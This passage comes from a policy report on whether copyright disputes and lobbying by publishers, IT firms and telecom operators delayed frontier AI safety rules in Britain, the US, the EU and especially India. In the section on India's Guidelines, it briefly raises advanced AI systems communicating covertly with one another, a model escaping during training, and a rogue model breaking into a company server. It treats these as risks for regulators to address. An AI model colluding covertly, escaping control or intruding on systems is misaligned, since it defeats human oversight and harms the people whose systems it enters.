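This could be an example of what Leicht fears, a politician answering public concern about AI with laws that have little to do with catastrophe. But Newsom objected to the design of SB 1047, and he signed SB 53 a year later. In New York, Governor Hochul signed laws on AI-generated performers in December 2025 and the RAISE Act later that month. In both states, the laws on performers came first but did not prevent a frontier law.

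The difference from Britain may stem largely from how the legislatures work. California and New York each enact hundreds of laws a year, and individual members can get their own bills far through the process. In Britain the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and its 2026 programme had only 37 bills. A copyright bill is much more likely to displace a frontier AI bill from a list that short.

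### Copyright in the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dealt with copyright and safety at the same time, so it is the most likely place for copyright to have taken time from safety.

The copyright dispute probably took little expert time away from the catastrophic-risk rules, because separate working groups handled copyright and systemic risk. The groups shared a timetable and the staff of the AI Office, however. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, and the Commission published it nearly ten weeks late. Because all the chapters came out together, a delay over copyright could have held up the safety chapter. Such a delay would have done little damage, since the legal duties began on 2 August regardless.

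Copyright disputes may even have protected the safety chapter by drawing lobbying away from it. Corporate Europe Observatory's source said the technology industry fought that chapter much less hard, and lobbyists who meet the Commission about copyright have less time to discuss outside evaluation. But this explanation rests largely on one anonymous person's impression, and companies may have fought less over safety simply because those rules would cost them less.

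The code's structure also limited the damage. Developers could sign its chapters separately, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. xAI still has to show by other means that it meets its copyright duties. If the Commission had offered the code as a single document, xAI might have refused all of it because of copyright.

### What experiments can show about attention

The best-known evidence on competition between AI issues comes from experiments that the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi published in 2025. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions.

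The researchers ran three preregistered online survey experiments. Participants read news headlines, some presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, others covering its immediate effects on society, and others its benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

Headlines about catastrophe did not reduce participants' concern about immediate harms. They were much more worried about those harms than about existential risk, whichever headlines they had read.

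These results are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, but they don't test the reverse, whether concern about copyright displaces concern about catastrophic risk. Concern about catastrophe might be easier to displace because it starts lower.

The participants were also members of the public, who don't have to divide a limited number of hearing days among issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it doesn't show how institutions set their agendas or divide their funding, expertise and attention.

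Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that governments can deal with only a few issues at a time at the highest level, so they often ignore a problem for years and then rush to address it. By this account, a copyright dispute can delay a frontier AI bill even if ministers care about both. But an accident could also push catastrophic risk to the top of the agenda very quickly, whatever publishers were asking for.

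*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) objects to the distraction argument that even if concern about existential risk and investment in AI rose together, ChatGPT could have caused both. The same objection applies to copyright. Britain had a copyright dispute and no frontier bill, but this does not establish that the dispute delayed the bill. Kyle's decision to put both subjects in one bill is better evidence that it did, because it is a specific step connecting the two.

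A more direct experiment would have legislators or their staff read about copyright, frontier AI or neither, and then divide a fixed number of hearing days among several AI issues. If those who read about copyright gave fewer days to catastrophic risk than those who read about neither, copyright would have displaced it. If they took the extra days for copyright from other issues, such as self-driving cars, there would be no displacement of catastrophic risk.

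## Publishers, IT firms and telecom operators in India's AI rules

India has no law on frontier AI, and no Indian company trains frontier models. Its publishers, IT firms and telecom operators have lobbied over AI mostly as owners of training data or as customers. Their lobbying is therefore an example of what incumbents ask for before anyone has proposed duties specific to frontier AI.

Hardware explains part of the gap. In *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published in November 2025, a government committee counted 38,231 AI processors available to start-ups and researchers at subsidised rates. A training run above the American threshold would need about 32,000 H100s for three months, which is most of that pool even if every processor in it were an H100. A duty based on computing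 power would therefore fall almost entirely on foreign developers for now.

Indian companies might welcome rules that applied only to their foreign suppliers, but some have close ties to those suppliers. The two largest mobile operators, Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel, have given customers free subscriptions to Google's Gemini and to the AI search service Perplexity.

### A compulsory licence for AI training

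The biggest dispute between Indian incumbents over AI has been about copyright. In April 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), part of the commerce ministry, appointed a committee to study it. DPIIT published the committee's working paper on 8 December.

The committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025), developers could not bypass paywalls and would have to disclose the categories and sources of their training data.

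In return, developers would pay royalties. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* explains that a government-appointed committee would set the rate as a percentage of a developer's worldwide revenue from models trained on copyrighted work. A new non-profit body would collect the money and distribute it through copyright societies, and creators outside the societies could register for a share. Developers already earning money from such models would also owe royalties.

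If the royalty rate were 1 percent, a developer earning $10 billion a year from its models would pay $100 million. Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reported that royalties fall due only on commercial launch, so a lab that had trained an equally capable model but not sold it would owe nothing. The plan would therefore do little to slow the training of a dangerous model or its use inside a lab.

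#### Who sat on the committee

BananaIP's *Government of India Constitutes Committee on AI and Copyright* lists eight members: two DPIIT officials, one from MeitY, two employees of the IT trade body Nasscom, two copyright lawyers and a law professor. None came from a publisher, record company or film studio. Sharma's *Ahead of first meet, key member seeks removal* (2025) reports that one member complained that DPIIT had appointed them without asking, and wanted to be replaced by someone with AI expertise.

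Nasscom had more seats than any other body outside government, but it lost. The committee adopted the compulsory licence by a majority, and Nasscom submitted a dissent in August 2025. The main positions were:

| | Can developers train without asking? | Can the owner refuse? | Must developers pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasscom | Yes, if they have lawful access | Yes, through a machine-readable notice or a contract | Only if they need a licence for work the owner has withheld |
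| Content industry | No | Yes | Yes, at a negotiated price |
| Committee majority, with MeitY's support | Yes, if they have lawful access | No | Yes, a share of revenue |

Nasscom wanted an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Its position belongs in the mixed category because its members include Google and Microsoft as well as Indian IT-services companies such as Infosys.

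Nasscom, the trade body for India's IT-services companies, asked for rules that make it easier to train AI models, even though AI increasingly does the programming work these companies sell. This contradicts Ball's theory. The companies also hope to sell AI services, which may matter more to them than protecting their programming work.

The committee thought an exception would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation". It rejected opt-outs because small creators often don't know that a developer has copied their work. It also considered voluntary licences unworkable, since a developer would have to negotiate with a vast number of owners.

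The Digital News Publishers Association welcomed the committee when DPIIT created it, according to the Storyboard18 report *Govt sets up panel on AI and Copyright*. But the content industry wanted voluntary licences, and the committee's plan took away publishers' right to withhold consent. A newspaper that cared more about being able to refuse than about being paid would have been better off under Nasscom's proposal.

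CCIA, the US trade group that also lobbied for preemption, sent its comments in February 2026. Its *Response to Working Paper* (2026) describes CCIA's members as relying on copyright rules that "prioritize innovation and public access to information", a view closer to Nasscom's than to the publishers'.

#### What the government has done since

DPIIT gave the public 30 days to comment, then extended the deadline to 6 February 2026. It had promised a second paper, on questions such as who owns AI-generated work, by the same month. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not yet prepared it.

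Meanwhile the Delhi High Court issued an interim order in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. It was the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright, and Srinivas and Vinu's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (2026) called it a narrow escape for OpenAI. Publishers have not accepted that the order settles the matter. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), warned developers against misreading it, an argument in which the newspaper has an obvious interest.

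So far neither industry has obtained the law it wanted. There is little sign that their dispute delayed rules on catastrophic risk, because the commerce ministry handled copyright and MeitY handled AI safety.

### The telecom regulator's plan and the standards bodies

In July 2023 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) recommended an independent statutory authority to regulate AI in every industry, with binding rules for high-risk uses that directly affect people. This was the most ambitious AI regulation any Indian regulator had proposed, but it dealt with uses of AI and included no separate duties for frontier developers.

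TRAI opened its consultation in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and focused on AI and big data in telecommunications. Operators' responses are therefore weak evidence of their views on duties for frontier AI. The recommendation to create a regulator was TRAI's own, so it does not show that operators wanted one.

The government has not created the authority. Ravindran and colleagues instead recommended an AI Governance Group, a small body to coordinate ministries and existing regulators. TRAI would be a member. Telecom operators would still deal mainly with a regulator they already know, but no evidence shows that they lobbied for this.

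India's standards work has gone further than its legislation. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical body under the telecom department, has issued a voluntary standard for testing whether AI systems are fair. It is developing another on robustness in telecom networks and has drafted a common format for recording AI incidents in telecoms and other critical digital infrastructure. The format could help investigators notice that the same model had failed at several companies, but the draft does not itself require anyone to report incidents.

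The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) runs India's general AI standards committee. The committee's roster, *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee*, includes universities, MeitY and at least three people from Nasscom. Ravindran and colleagues list 26 standards that the committee has published or adopted, all of which come from the international bodies ISO and IEC. One is ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. Companies that shape standards at the international committee SC 42 can therefore influence Indian standards without lobbying in Delhi. The 26 standards cover data quality, terminology and management, and none limits a frontier model's capabilities.

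### Who wrote the AI Governance Guidelines

The Guidelines began with an advisory group that the government set up in 2023. A sub-committee wrote a first draft, which MeitY published for comment in January 2025. The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions from companies, trade associations, universities, think tanks, public bodies and individuals. In July it formed an 11-member committee to review them and write the final text.

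Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee. Most of the other members came from government or public bodies, including MeitY, the telecom department and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. No member represented a telecom operator, publisher or bank.

But some committee members had close ties to the technology industry. Debjani Ghosh, who sat on the committee as a NITI Aayog fellow, was Nasscom's president until 2024. Sharad Sharma co-founded iSPIRT, a think tank for India's software-product industry. Rahul Matthan is a partner at the law firm Trilegal.

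Sharma's think tank, iSPIRT, may have influenced the text. The committee recommended "techno-legal" measures, which build legal requirements into software so that the system enforces them, and cited a September 2025 iSPIRT explainer on the idea. It also discussed applying an Indian system for sharing data with consent to AI training. The government already favoured this approach, having built national identity and payment systems on similar principles, so iSPIRT may have been supporting an existing policy.

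Banks had a less direct way to influence the Guidelines. The Guidelines' seven principles come from a committee that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, set up to study AI in finance. Executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft sat on that committee, as did four people who later helped write the Guidelines. One principle is that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".

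The Reserve Bank's committee had also recommended leniency towards a financial company's first or one-off AI failure. Ravindran and colleagues noted this advice but left enforcement to each industry's regulator. Leniency makes sense if a bank's chatbot misstates a fee, because the bank can correct the error and compensate the customer. It is a poor rule for catastrophic risk, because the first failure may itself be the catastrophe.

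### What the Guidelines do about loss of control

Ravindran and colleagues listed loss of control as one of six types of AI risk, alongside malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risk and threats to national security. They warned that advanced systems might communicate covertly with one another and cause "disruptive loss of control". They also included autonomous weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but didn't mention a model helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

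Their main remedy was human oversight at critical decision points. Where a system acts too fast for a person to intervene, as in automated share trading, they suggested circuit breakers to stop it. They also called for monitoring, testing and audit trails, especially in critical industries.

These measures suit an AI system that a company has installed in a power grid or a stock exchange, but they would do less about a model that escaped during training, before any Indian company had deployed it. The committee encouraged companies to publish reports on risks and proposed a national incident database that would collect reports without the threat of penalties. It did not recommend legally requiring developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks or undergo outside audits.

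Since 2022, the Indian government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, has required organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours. If a rogue model broke into an Indian company's server, the company would probably have to report it even if nobody was hurt. The American frontier laws usually would not require the model's developer to report such a break-in. However, the company's report may include little about why the model did it.

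#### The government's case for a light approach

The committee concluded in November 2025 that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", arguing that existing laws already covered many harms. For example, India can prosecute people who use deepfakes to impersonate others, and its data-protection law governs the use of personal data in training. MeitY's junior minister, Jitin Prasada, made a similar argument to the upper house of parliament in December.

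Economic growth was another reason. The committee expected AI to raise productivity and bring services to people in more languages, and feared that heavy compliance costs would burden a young industry. The committee also cited regulators' limited capacity. An agency without staff who can test a frontier model might approve a dangerous one or delay a harmless one.

The committee wanted rules to follow evidence of harm in India and advised regulators to prioritize "real and present" harm. This is sensible for discrimination or fraud, which produce complaints and court cases, but it works badly for catastrophic risk because the damage would have happened by the time India had its own evidence. Foreign incidents and laboratory tests could provide earlier evidence.

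Prasada also said that the Guidelines did not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment* (2025). That overstates what they can do, because they have no legal force and only a law could stop a company from deploying such a system. The committee expected that some voluntary measures might become compulsory and that India might eventually adopt new laws.

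### Did industry keep frontier duties out?

Industry probably did not need to keep frontier duties out of the Guidelines, because the government had not proposed any. The January draft already relied on voluntary commitments and an incident database, so the revision did not remove frontier duties, although LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) called the final text a significantly changed version of that draft. In California, by contrast, Newsom vetoed a bill that contained such duties.

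India came closest to requiring approval for AI models in March 2024. The IT ministry (MeitY), worried about misleading and biased answers before an election, told online platforms to get the government's permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested models. Start-up founders and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. This suggests business opposition can change Indian AI policy quickly, but the best-known objections came from the AI industry, not from banks or telecom operators.

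The government has also imposed strict duties on powerful companies when the harm was visible. In February 2026 it gave online platforms three hours to remove AI-generated content after an order from a court or competent authority, which shows that it was willing to regulate large technology companies in some cases. Unlike catastrophic risk, deepfakes had angry victims and were on the political agenda.

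Industry may still have influenced which ideas officials considered. A committee with several members from the technology world might never have discussed an audit requirement, which would leave no rejected clause to find. The Guidelines don't break down the 2,500 submissions by organisation or position, so they don't show whether trade bodies argued against duties for frontier AI or ignored them.

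The government's position changed during 2026. In July MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that existing laws had dealt with the first problems but that India might need a new one (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month on subjects including safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological harm, and said that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" (The New Indian Express, 2026, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*).

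Two weeks later Vaishnaw said AI's risks now justified a law. He also urged leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, but did not explain why the government had changed its mind, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). None of these statements cited a request from publishers, IT firms or telecom operators as a reason.

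The ministry has delayed the consultation paper, citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (6 December 2026). It may be adding frontier models to a paper that Vaishnaw had described mainly in terms of deepfakes and harm to users, or it may just need more time.
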